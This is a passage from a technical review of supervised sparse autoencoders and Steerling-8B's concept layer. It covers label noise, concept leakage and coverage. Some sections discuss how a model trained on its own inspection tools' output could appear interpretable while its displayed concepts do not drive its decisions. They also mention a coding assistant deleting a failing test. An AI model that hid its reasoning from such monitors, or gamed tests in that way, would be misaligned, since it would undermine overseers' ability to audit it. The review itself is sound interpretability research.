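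If the false alarms are scattered at random, a latent trained on enough data can still rank passages correctly, because passages with the concept are 95 times as likely to be labelled with it as passages without. Consistent mistakes do more harm. Suppose the concept is deception, and most of the false alarms are stories in which a character lies. The training data then contains about ten such stories for every genuine case, all with the same label, and the latent will learn to detect the stories too.

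The closest experiments used concept bottleneck models, which are related to supervised SAEs. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) took bird photographs labelled with 112 attributes and flipped each label at random with a fixed probability. The model predicted the attributes first, then the species.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy, all attributes | Most affected 23% | Other attributes | Accuracy, species |
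|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | not reported | not reported | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 66.5% | 99.0% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 39.6% | 98.6% | 4.0% |

Labels were flipped at the same rate for every attribute, but nearly all the harm was to a minority of them. At the highest noise level, the model did worse on these attributes than a coin toss would, even though 60% of their labels were still correct. Park and colleagues suggest that rare concepts suffer most because random flipping gives every concept a similar number of positive labels. If a concept occurs in 0.1% of images, flipping 10% of the labels leaves fewer than 1 in 100 positive labels correct.

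Changes to training can reduce the harm from wrong labels. Park and colleagues used a method that favours solutions less affected by small shifts in the weights, which raised accuracy on the most affected attributes by about 4 percentage points. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on preferences between labels, and reports that this usually preserved concept detection better when labels were flipped at random. Both studies tested only random errors.

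### A hundred labels

Disentanglement researchers had already found that a few labels can help a lot. After the impossibility theorem, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained more than 52,000 models on four image datasets in which every factor was known. They labelled only 100 or 1,000 images and used the labels either to choose the best of many models trained without labels, or during training, by adding a cross-entropy term for the labelled images to the loss.

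With 100 labels, adding the term gave the best result in 70.5% of comparisons. Training on the labelled images alone was worse than either approach. Adding the term still gave the best result in 64.8% of comparisons when the researchers rounded the labels to at most five values, and in 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. When they labelled only two factors, it did so in half of comparisons with 100 labels and 62.6% with 1,000. They recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

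In most of these datasets, a hundred random images include many examples of a typical factor value. A hundred random passages would probably include no examples of a concept that occurs in one passage in 1,000, so the result applies only after someone has found passages that contain the concept.

Unlabelled data can also help a classifier, so a reserved latent might outperform a plain probe. Berkhahn, Keys and colleagues trained a network to both reconstruct and classify handwritten digits (*Augmenting Variational Autoencoders with Sparse Labels*, 2019). With 100 labels, it classified 80.8% of new digits correctly, compared with 76.3% for the same classifier trained without reconstruction. With 1,000 labels, the figures were 93.5% and 90.2%, and with all 60,000 they were nearly equal. Reconstruction helped by improving the layers beneath the classifier. An SAE can benefit less from this,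 because its encoder is a single layer on top of a model that doesn't change.

### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, used a few labels to choose where a network stores a concept. They trained a small autoencoder (not a sparse autoencoder) on colours and reserved one direction for "red", using about 83 labels among 96,064 training samples. The network turns a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five numbers, rescales them to form a vector $z$ of length 1, and reconstructs the colour from $z$.

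For a batch of $B$ samples, the loss has three parts:

$$L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\frac{\lambda_{sep}}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(z_i\cdot z_j)^{100}+\lambda_{red}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{red}}(1-z_i\cdot v).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second spreads the colours out. Because of the exponent, it hardly affects two colours with a similarity of 0.9 ($0.9^{100}\approx 0.00003$), but it strongly repels two with a similarity of 0.99 ($0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$). The third pulls only the samples labelled red towards the chosen direction $v$, so a missing label never counts as evidence that a colour isn't red.

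To suppress red, Fraser and Wielopolski subtracted the part of $z$ that points along $v$. The reconstruction error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 they would expect if the network produced middle grey instead. Purple and lime were unaffected. They also tried deleting the red dimension permanently, but this damaged cyan as much as red, because the network had used the same dimension for both. In a second version, they pushed every colour out of the red dimension early in training, then used the labels to bring red back in. Deleting the dimension from this version raised the error for red to 0.34 and left cyan intact.

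All 60 training runs of each version put red in the intended place. However, the selectivity of deletion varied considerably between runs, and the error figures come from one model in each set of 60, chosen for its selectivity. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed weights for the loss terms that worked well, so they changed the weights during training on schedules they tuned by hand.

The experiment shows that training can fix a concept's location even when most of its examples are unlabelled, since pure red received its label only 8% of the time. But it says little about false alarms. The chance of a label was

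$$0.08\left[r\left(1-\frac{g}{2}-\frac{b}{2}\right)\right]^8,$$

where $r$, $g$ and $b$ are the colour's values between 0 and 1. This is about 0.8% for orange and exactly zero for blue, so nearly all the wrong labels went to colours close to red.

The task was also easier than the share of labelled samples, about 0.09%, suggests. The training set contained only 512 different colours, each appearing about 188 times, so there was roughly one label for every six colours. Similar colours also have similar input values, which helps a label on one shade of red influence the others. By contrast, two passages about deception may have few words in common. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that language may need a larger share of labels. A later post about the work, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, names transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, as the most pressing next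 test. It also raises the possibility that a larger model could represent a concept without using the reserved direction.

### Learning from positive-only labels

Sparse Concept Anchoring can ignore unlabelled examples because the other loss terms keep the colours apart. With cross-entropy alone, a latent trained only on positive labels could get a perfect score by firing on everything, so training also needs some information about negatives.

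The standard solution uses the concept's overall frequency. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, start from the fact that an unlabelled collection is a mixture of positives and negatives. Let $\pi$ be the share of positives. Let $R_u^-$ be the average loss from calling every unlabelled example "absent", and $R_p^-$ the average loss from calling the known positives "absent". Subtracting the positives' share from the total leaves the part due to real negatives:

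$$R_u^- - \pi R_p^-.$$

If a concept occurs in 10% of passages, and the two averages are 0.30 and 2.0, the negatives account for $0.30-0.1\times2.0=0.10$.

A flexible model can exploit this formula by memorizing the known positives. If it becomes so sure of them that $R_p^-$ rises to 5.0, the result is $0.30-0.50=-0.20$. A real loss cannot be negative, but training would keep pushing the number down. Kiryo and colleagues therefore stop it at zero:

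$$L=\pi R_p^+ + \max\{0,\;R_u^- - \pi R_p^-\},$$

where $R_p^+$ is the average loss from calling the known positives "present".

They tested this by training a network to tell even digits from odd ones with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled images. The network trained without the limit overfitted badly, while the one trained with it had the lowest loss on new images, lower even than a network trained on 100 labelled even digits and 50 labelled odd ones.

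The method needs an estimate of $\pi$ for every concept. This is harder to get for a rare concept than for even digits, which make up about half the images. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the loss to cases where one class is much rarer than the other. The known positives must also be a random sample of all positives. If a language model tags "hepatitis" only when it is the main topic, the sample will leave out passing mentions, and the formula will not correct for that.

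Guide Labs used this kind of loss in Atlas to train the annotator model that labelled 1.5 trillion tokens. It combined the loss with a cross-entropy term that applies only to the concepts a passage is known to contain. Guide Labs then trained a language model, Steerling-8B, on those labels.

### The concept layer in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden words rather than by predicting the next one. Its concept layer sits just before the output and learns together with the rest of the model, whereas an SAE is trained on a finished model. The layer splits the hidden state $h$, the model's activation vector for one token, into three parts:

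$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon.$$

The first sum covers the 33,732 labelled concepts, each with a score $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned direction $K_i$. The second sum has the same form and covers a much larger set of concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is the rest of $h$. Because the three parts always add up to $h$, the model could in principle put everything in the residual. Guide Labs discourages this by randomly dropping parts of the residual during training.

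Training combines four losses:

1. The prediction loss measures how well the model fills in the hidden words.
2. The concept loss compares the scores of the labelled concepts with the labels.
3. The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to represent what is left of $h$ after subtracting the concepts that the labels mark as present.
4. The independence loss penalizes correlation between the labelled and discovered parts, so that they don't store the same information twice.

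Early in training, the model uses the labels instead of its own unreliable concept scores, then gradually switches to the scores as they improve. This also makes it harder for the model to encode other information in a concept's score.

The labels describe passages, but the scores belong to tokens. G-SAE copied each passage label to every token, whereas Steerling-8B combines the token scores into one score for the passage:

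$$k^{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_t).$$

Token scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give a passage score of $1-0.9\times0.8\times0.5=0.64$. One confident token is enough for a high score, so the rule doesn't force "the" to count as toxic just because it appears in an insult. However, the rule doesn't determine which token fires, so a concept could fire on the last word of a passage instead of on the words that express it, and the loss would be just as low.

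Small scores also add up. If each of 150 tokens scores 0.01, the passage scores 0.78. For the passage to score 0.01, the token scores have to average about 0.00007.

### Whether a missing label counts as "absent"

Guide Labs describes its labels as positive-only. An earlier account by its founders and a colleague, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, says explicitly that an unlabelled concept is "unknown" rather than "negative". But both accounts then use ordinary cross-entropy, summed over all the labelled concepts:

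$$L_{concept}=-\sum_c\left[y_c\log k_c^{\text{passage}}+(1-y_c)\log(1-k_c^{\text{passage}})\right].$$

The published loss treats unlabelled concepts as absent. When a passage has no label for concept $c$, $y_c$ is 0 and the second term penalizes any sign of the concept. The annotator predicted about 8 labels per passage on held-out text, so the other 33,700 or so concepts would count as absent.

The rule for combining tokens offers no protection here. For an unlabelled concept, the loss becomes

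$$-\log(1-k_c^{\text{passage}})=-\sum_t\log(1-k_{c,t}),$$

which is the same as telling every token separately that the concept is absent.

This choice is defensible because the annotator scored every passage for every concept, so a missing label usually means that the concept scored below a threshold, which is some evidence that it is absent. Mistral's original tags offered no such evidence. But the annotator also limited how many concepts it listed per passage, so a passage with many concepts may lose correct labels.

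If the annotator misses half of a concept's occurrences at random, the best score for a passage with the concept is about 0.5 instead of 1, but passages with the concept would still rank above those without it. If the annotator always misses one form of the concept, such as passing mentions of hepatitis, the model learns to ignore that form.

A missing label also affects the discovered concepts. The reconstruction loss subtracts only what the labels mark as present, so when the label for hepatitis is missing, the discovered concepts have to represent any hepatitis information in $h$. The independence loss discourages this, so the outcome is uncertain. Guide Labs could have tested this by also using its annotator's positive-only loss in Steerling-8B, but it reports no such comparison.

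### Concept loss and compute

Guide Labs trained a series of models smaller than Steerling-8B to test whether the concept layer works better at scale. As compute rose about thirtyfold, the concept loss on held-out passages fell from just under 0.003 to just over 0.002, both in models that fill in words and in models that predict the next word. A curve fitted to the smaller models predicted Steerling-8B's concept loss to within 0.0004.

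The losses look tiny because nearly all the answers are "absent". If they are averages over all 33,732 concepts, as their size suggests, a model could get a loss of about 0.0023 without reading the passage, by giving every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732. Using each concept's frequency instead would lower the loss further. The loss fell with compute, but it doesn't show how well the model detects any particular concept.

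Ismail and colleagues measured detection with AUC and found it flat across model sizes. A model can reduce its loss by making its probabilities more accurate without ranking passages any better, so the two results may be compatible. Both measures compare the model with machine labels, so a model that copied the annotator's mistakes would score well on both.

Other results are more encouraging. Steerling-8B's independence loss was lower than predicted from the small models (1.55 against 2.19). A language model judge rated how well the words each concept promotes match its name, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5 against a predicted 3.87. Steerling-8B, whose concept layer makes up about 4% of its parameters, also came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Imperfect labels evidently didn't prevent the model from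 learning language, and many concepts ended up promoting words that fit their names.

### Pairs of texts instead of labels

Another approach uses pairs of texts that differ in only a few ways, and nobody has to label which concepts changed. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The descriptions differ in appeal, colour and finish, but both describe round frames.

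The method takes the activations of the two texts, $x$ and $\tilde x$, and trains an autoencoder on the difference $\delta=\tilde x-x$. If the model stores concepts along fixed directions, everything the texts share cancels out. Training then minimizes

$$\|\delta-\hat\delta\|^2$$

while keeping the average sum of the latents' absolute values below a limit, so that the autoencoder explains each difference with as few changes as it can.

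Joshi and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this method recovers the true changes, apart from their order and scale. The proof requires that, for any two concepts that vary, some pairs change the first but not the second. With legal language and formal tone, for example, some pairs must change only the tone and others only the legal language. The amounts of change must also vary continuously, and the activation must have at least as many entries as there are varying concepts.

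The table shows how closely the learned latents matched the known concepts in Gemma 2 2B. A score of 1 is a perfect match. GemmaScope is a set of SAEs that Google trained on large amounts of general text. The fourth column gives the score of the best of three ordinary SAEs trained for the comparison.

| Data | Shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Best other SAE | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
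| Words in two languages | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The advantage was largest for correlated concepts, which ordinary SAEs are most likely to merge, but that test used simple word pairs. On the more realistic datasets in the last four rows, the gains over ordinary SAEs were mostly small, and the probe did best every time, often by a wide margin.

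The texts in those datasets also came already paired to contrast in a particular way, and making such pairs takes some of the same work as labelling. Joshi and colleagues say that in practice users could pair texts at random, but the proof may not cover such pairs, because random texts can differ in almost any concept and there may be far more concepts than the 2,304 entries in Gemma's activations. Users still have to find out what each latent means. To steer the model's use of gender, for example, the researchers picked the latent that correlated best with gender labels.

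### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have trained the same SAE on hand labels and machine labels for the same concepts and measured how the errors in each affect it. Park and colleagues tested random label errors in concept bottleneck models, and Locatello and colleagues tested them in disentanglement, but neither group used a real annotator's mistakes.

A first test could use G-SAE's 24 kinds of private information, because their labels mark individual words. A language model could relabel the same texts. Researchers would then train one SAE on the original labels, one on the machine labels, and one on the original labels with random errors added at the machine's rates of misses and false alarms. If the SAE trained on machine labels did worse than the one trained with random errors, the difference would show how much more harm consistent mistakes do than random ones. Repeating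 the test at several noise levels, and with concepts that occur in 0.1% to 10% of passages, would show when labels become too poor to use. Each version would also need a plain probe trained on the same labels and a test set that experts had checked independently.

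## Whether a supervised feature shows what the model itself uses

Even with perfect labels, a supervised feature may not be one the model uses. If a supervised latent detects deception in every test passage, the model's activations must contain information about deception, but the model may not use that information when it predicts the next word.

A customer's wording, for example, may reveal their nationality. A probe could then detect nationality from the activations even if the model would give every customer the same reply. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know whether nationality affects the reply, and even an accurate probe can't show that.

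Yang and colleagues take AlignSAE's latents as evidence that GPT-2 encodes the relevant information in a form that is easy to read. But they attribute the one-to-one match between latents and relations to their training objective, and accept that it may not reflect how GPT-2 organizes the information.

### What labels can distort

Training a plain probe doesn't change the model. The probe learns to use whatever best predicts the labels, whether or not the model uses it. Guide Labs cites studies in which probes recovered information from randomized representations, and others in which probes found features that the model encoded but did not use.

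Fitting an SAE to a finished model doesn't change the model, but the labels affect how the SAE divides up the activations. Where an ordinary SAE has one latent for swear words and another for threats, training with a toxicity label may merge them, even if the model treats the two differently.

The labels also act mainly on the encoder, which detects the concept, while steering uses the decoder. AlignSAE's ablations show that steering can work even when detection fails. Without the answer loss, detection fell to chance but most swaps still succeeded, though only at a strength of 100 instead of the usual 2.

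Successful steering, as in AlignSAE's swaps or G-SAE's toxicity tests, is better evidence than detection that the model uses a feature. But it shows only that the model responds to a vector researchers add, which the model may never produce by itself.

When a model has a built-in concept layer, as Steerling-8B does, training on the concept labels changes the model itself. This can be an advantage, because training can make the model rely on the labelled concepts. But the model may also learn to store extra information in the concept scores or to send information through paths that bypass them. An auditor's findings also apply only to that model, not to one trained without the labels.

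### A task whose workings were already known

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tested supervised features on a task that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The earlier work found that GPT-2 detects which name is repeated and where it occurs, then copies the other name. Attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between words, do most of this.

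Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). They then approximated a head's activation as the average activation plus one vector for each attribute:

$$\hat a = \bar a + u_{IO} + u_S + u_{Pos}.$$

The vector for "IO is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where Mary is the right answer, minus the average over all sentences. These vectors form a supervised feature dictionary rather than an SAE, since there is no encoder and each feature always has the same strength. If the activations contain no linearly readable information about an attribute, its vectors shrink to zero as the data grows, but a nonzero vector could still represent information that the model doesn't use.

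They checked for this in three ways:

1. **Approximation.** They replaced the activations of groups of heads with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name. They also did the reverse, removing the reconstruction and leaving only the average activation and the unexplained remainder. If the dictionary had missed something important, the model would still have done better than with the average alone.
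2. **Control.** To change the answer from John to Mary, they subtracted John's vector and added Mary's. An edit counted as correct if the model then predicted the same word as it did with the real activation from a sentence where only that name was different.
3. **Interpretation.** They broke the heads' attention scores down into interactions between pairs of features, and compared these with what the earlier account of the task predicted.

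The supervised dictionaries passed all three tests. Their reconstructions were sufficient and necessary for the task, the edits gave precise control, and most interactions were close to zero except those the earlier account predicted.

The same tests need adjusting for unsupervised SAEs, which may represent "IO is Mary" with several latents. Makelov and colleagues therefore let each edit remove one latent and add another. They also measured how much of the activation the edit replaced, because otherwise an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and positions would get a perfect score by overwriting everything.

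Standard SAEs trained on sentences from the task reconstructed the activations well but were much worse than the supervised dictionaries at editing. Gated SAEs (a variant with a separate mechanism for deciding which latents fire) and especially top-k SAEs came close to the supervised dictionaries. Both did better when the researchers chose whichever latents worked for each edit than when they chose latents by how closely they matched the attribute. SAEs trained on general web text did poorly at both reconstruction and editing.

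As a control, Makelov and colleagues froze an SAE's decoder at random values, and editing became significantly worse. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE whose decoder stayed near its random starting point, and editing with it worked as well as with a fully trained SAE. Their version would therefore be a harder control, including for supervised features.

This is the best evidence that supervised features can match what a model uses, but it comes from one small model and templated sentences. The researchers took their attributes from an earlier causal study of the same task. They found that the choice of attributes was crucial and that the alternatives they tried worked no better. Someone who wants a latent for toxicity usually has no causal study to start from.

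### Concept leakage

A supervised unit can affect the output and still be misleading if it carries more information than its name suggests. Researchers call this concept leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage between concepts, where one concept's unit carries information about another, from task leakage, where

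$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y).$$

Here $C_i$ is the true label for a concept, $\hat C_i$ is the unit's output, and $Y$ is the correct answer to the task. The mutual information $I$ measures how much information one quantity carries about another. The inequality means that the unit's output carries more information about the answer than the concept's true label does.

Leakage is easy because a supervised unit outputs a number rather than a yes or no. Suppose a toxicity unit gives 0.91 for insults written by men and 0.93 for insults written by women. Both values fit the label "toxic", and the cross-entropy differs by only about 0.02, but a later layer could read the writer's gender from the difference. Debole and colleagues describe a classifier that recognizes a man partly by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

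The reconstruction loss in SCAR and G-SAE could have a similar effect, since it rewards a reserved latent for carrying anything that helps rebuild the activation. AlignSAE deliberately introduces leakage, as defined above. Its label records only what a question is about, such as a birth city, but its answer loss trains the latent's strength to help predict which city.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80% and the model reaches 86%, the leakage is 6 percentage points. But a model with poor concept predictions could leak and still stay below 80%, so a score of zero doesn't rule out leakage. Debole and colleagues add concepts in order, from least to most related to the task, and check at each step whether the learned concepts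 carry more information about the answer than the true ones.

Leakage also undermines corrections by users. When someone changes a score from 0.91 to 1, they erase the information hidden in the score along with the error, and the model's predictions may get worse.

### Attempts to prevent leakage

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei and colleagues tried three remedies for leakage: training the concept detector before the task, adding unlabelled units to absorb the extra information, and removing correlations between the concepts. Leakage persisted with all three.

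One of their tests used only detectors for "4" and "5" to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Knowing whether a digit is a 4 or a 5 doesn't help with the other eight digits, since four are even and four are odd. But the detectors' scores still allowed good predictions, because the score for "4" roughly preserved the main way the images varied. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that computing a score projects the image onto the detector's weights, which keeps some of the image's structure. So leakage can occur even when the detectors aren't trained to help with the task.

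Another remedy is to feed the true labels forward during training, so that later layers never receive the detector's scores and can't learn to exploit them. But true labels are unavailable when people use the model. As a compromise, Guide Labs switched Steerling-8B only halfway from the labels to its own scores during the main training run.

Guide Labs compared this half-and-half schedule, on a smaller model, with one that phased out the true labels completely. A language model judge rated how well the concepts' words matched their names. The rating rose to about 3.7 out of 5 with the half-and-half schedule but stalled near 2.6 with the other. Language ability was about the same with both.

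This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because a concept called "sports" could promote all the right words and still carry information about gender. Guide Labs also phased out the true labels in a later stage of Steerling-8B's training, which could let leakage return, although the ratings hardly changed when it did the same at the end of training for a set of smaller models. A direct measure of leakage, such as the one from Debole and colleagues, would be more convincing.

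### The forum criticism of Steerling-8B

In a forum post about the model *Steerling-8B*, one critic objects to any training on concept labels, calling it an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique". The term means training a model on the output of the tools that people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model learns to produce the desired tool output, so Steerling-8B could appear interpretable while the concepts it displays have no causal effect on its decisions.

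The technique is most dangerous when training penalizes what the tool reveals, because the model can then reduce the penalty by hiding it. Steerling-8B is trained with labels to report what a passage contains, which creates less pressure to hide anything. But it could still learn to report concepts correctly while basing its predictions on something else.

According to Guide Labs' account of the model, the last step before the output is linear, so the score for any word is an exact sum of contributions from the labelled concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual. Removing one concept's contribution while holding everything else fixed changes the word's score by exactly that amount, so the concepts have a causal effect in this narrow sense.

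The sum would be exact for any set of concepts, though, because Steerling-8B calculates the residual by subtraction. Suppose the word "doctor" has a score of 5, made up of 2 from the labelled concepts, 2 from the discovered ones and 1 from the residual. If meaningless directions replaced the concepts and contributed 7 and −4, the residual would become 2 and the total would still be 5. If the model recalculated the residual after someone removed a concept, the residual would restore what they had removed.

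Guide Labs therefore also reports how much of the output comes from concepts. It adds up the absolute values of the contributions and finds that labelled and discovered concepts together account for 88% in Steerling-8B. In the example, the original concepts would score 80% and the meaningless ones 85%, because large contributions raise the figure even when they cancel out. The measure also doesn't separate the labelled concepts from the roughly 100,000 discovered ones, which have no labels to fix their meaning.

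Randomly dropping parts of the residual during training puts some pressure on the model to use its concepts. Guide Labs also tried removing the whole residual from a smaller model, but performance fell too far. Even without the residual, predictions could have relied on the discovered concepts instead of the labelled ones.

An exact sum also can't show that a concept's name is complete. Guide Labs acknowledges this with the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The sum correctly predicts the effect of changing the concept, but the name is misleading. The concept layer also comes after all 32 of the model's main layers. Those layers may already have determined that the model will recommend a doctor, so a high score for "medical advice" may reflect that outcome rather than explain it. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim to make the whole model understandable.

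Steering provides a test whose result doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Late in Steerling-8B's main training run, Guide Labs added the directions of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the model's earlier layers. A language model judge scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the concept and for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
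|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

The directions clearly had an effect, but the quality of the text fell. For about a third of the concepts, the concept's own score stayed near zero no matter how strongly Guide Labs added its direction. This suggests the earlier layers did not represent those concepts along the directions the concept layer uses.

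Guide Labs attributes the failures to the absence of such interventions in the model's training. It then trained the model to recognize an added concept and produce words typical of it. This is a sensible way to make steering work, but because training directly rewarded that response, any later steering success is weaker evidence about what the model uses on its own.

The exact sum shows that the concepts have a causal effect, but they could still give a misleading account of the model's decisions.

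### Controls that would help to decide

Researchers could randomly shuffle the labels across examples and train the same SAE again. The reserved latents could then match the labels only by memorizing them, so they should do no better than chance on new examples. A harder test would use labels that are arbitrary but consistent, such as assigning each of six latents a range of surnames from AlignSAE's invented people. The latents could probably learn to detect these ranges, because the surname is in the question, but knowing the range wouldn't help GPT-2 answer. If these latents scored as well as the ones for relations, the original scores would not be evidence that GPT-2 uses what the relation latents detect.

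A shuffled-label control would also test Guide Labs' 88% figure. If the measure depends on having the right concepts, a small version of Steerling-8B trained on shuffled labels should score much lower. No published study seems to have run this control on a supervised SAE or on a concept layer of this kind.

Heap and colleagues ran a control for unsupervised SAEs by comparing trained models with untrained, random ones. They report in their paper, now called *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, that reconstruction quality and naming scores were often similar for both. They recommend making such comparisons routine and also measuring how abstract the features are.

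A supervised latent for profanity would probably do well even on an untrained model, since the activations still reveal the current word, but a latent for sarcasm should do much worse there. The difference in a latent's performance between the trained and untrained models would show how much of its success depends on what the model has learned, although the model might still not use the information the latent detects.

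One test is to predict an intervention's effects before running it. Makelov and colleagues came closest to this, because the model's real activation on the altered sentence gave them the correct result for each edit. For a toxicity latent, researchers could write down in advance which replies should change when they remove the latent's contribution and which should not. They should remove it from texts where it normally fires as well as add it elsewhere, since adding it shows only that the model can respond to it. Removing a random direction of the same size would show how much change to expect from any disturbance.

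A removal that had no effect would still be hard to interpret. Even without the supervised latent, the best remaining latent in G-SAE could usually detect the concept, so the model might rely on another copy. Researchers would have to remove the copies as well before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

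## Whether more labels bring wider coverage

A supervised latent exists only for a concept that somebody has listed, so even a perfectly faithful SAE can lack the concept an auditor needs. Atlas is the largest attempt to solve this by listing more concepts, with 33,732 labelled by machine. How well it succeeds depends on which of the three senses of coverage one means.

### Concepts listed

Guide Labs sorted the concept library by the subject headings that the US Library of Congress uses for books. Science has 38% of the concepts, technology and the social sciences have 15% each, and medicine has 8%. Analysis, geometry and algebra together have more than 3,700 concepts. Of about 6,500 detailed headings, roughly 2,600 have at least one concept.

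This distribution depends partly on how Guide Labs chose its sample, though Guide Labs attributes it to the training text and not to a decision about which subjects matter. The concepts come from a sample that Guide Labs balanced across five kinds of document, including academic writing and mathematics. Sources of those two kinds supplied less than 9% of the tokens in the text that Steerling-8B first trained on, while web pages and rewritten versions of them supplied about 84%.

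More text of the same kind would probably add concepts in the same subjects, but it would not add to the 8 labels about alignment, because those come from a fixed list that staff wrote.

Clustering also makes rare ideas less likely to get their own label. Clusters held an average of 175 distinct tags, and only about 1 million of the 14 million tags appeared more than 15 times. A behaviour that produced only a few unusual tags would probably have ended up in a neighbouring cluster, under that cluster's name.

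Guide Labs acknowledges that its concepts mostly describe what a passage is about rather than what the writer or model is doing. A concept for software testing would fire whether a coding assistant fixed a bug or deleted the failing test, so someone couldn't use it to tell which had happened. A concept for deception learned from such labels might fire on a news report about fraud but not on a false statement made in a confident, ordinary tone.

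Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes an audit that begins with a harmful output, identifies the concepts behind it, and suppresses them. In one example, a prompt leads the model to write instructions for explosive devices. This harm has an obvious subject and the auditor already has the output, whereas someone monitoring for a rare behaviour has to find the output first.

A missing concept is easier to add to the annotator than to the model. Guide Labs stored the annotator's vectors for about 11 billion passages, so a user with some labelled examples could train a small classifier on those vectors and search the whole collection. A behaviour that occurs in one passage in a million would appear in about 11,000 of them, although in web text, misconduct by coding assistants may be rarer than that. Adding a concept to Steerling-8B would require further training because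 the model has a fixed set of concept scores.

### Occurrences detected

Guide Labs doesn't report what share of a concept's occurrences the annotator catches. It tried to help rare concepts, partly by sampling them more often during training. The alignment labels also have their own threshold and limit per passage, so the thousands of subject labels don't displace them from the list. Even so, common concepts could have tens of thousands of training examples each.

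Two published results concern concept frequency, but neither measures detection. In the first, the judge's average score for concepts inherited from tags varied little between concepts (mean 3.51, standard deviation 0.41). Guide Labs concludes that quality does not depend on a few common concepts. But the judge scored only labels that passages already had, so a concept that the tagger usually missed could still get a high average.

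The second result is from the steering test, where Guide Labs reports that the concepts that did not respond were less frequent ones. Further training improved the average steering scores, but Guide Labs did not break the new scores down by concept frequency.

Steerling-8B's concept loss is no help here either. If the reported loss of about 0.002 is an average over all 33,732 concepts, the total is about 67 per passage. Now take a concept that occurs in one passage in 100,000, so that $p=0.00001$. A model that never looked for it, and always gave it probability $p$, would pay an average of

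$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)\approx 0.000125$$

per passage. Learning to detect the concept perfectly would reduce the total loss by about two parts in a million, which nobody would notice.

A useful test would need passages that people found without the annotator's help, for concepts at several levels of frequency. The share the annotator labelled correctly at each level would show how quickly detection declines as concepts become rarer.

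### Output explained

For the third sense of coverage, Guide Labs reports the share of the output that comes from concepts, which it calls concept contribution. If $\hat k$, $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$ are the labelled, discovered and residual parts of an activation, and $W_y$ is the vector of output weights for word $y$, then

$$\text{concept contribution}=\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|+|\varepsilon\cdot W_y|},$$

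averaged over many predictions. This was 0.851 at the end of the main training run. It rose to 0.876 after a second stage in which Guide Labs, among other changes, dropped parts of the residual at a rate of 30% instead of 10%. An earlier post, *Steerling-8B*, puts the share at over 84%.

The share for labelled concepts alone would be

$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|+|\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}.$$

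Guide Labs must compute the labelled, discovered and residual parts to get its published concept contribution, but it does not report the labelled share. The two figures could differ greatly. If the labelled part contributes 0.5, the discovered part 4 and the residual 0.6, concept contribution is 88% and the labelled share is 10%. With the first two values swapped, concept contribution is still 88%, but the labelled share is 78%.

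An ablation on a smaller model suggests that the discovered concepts account for much of the concept contribution. To save parameters, Guide Labs restricted the discovered concepts' directions to combinations of 256 shared directions and left the labelled concepts unchanged. Concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, which would be surprising if the discovered concepts had contributed little before the restriction.

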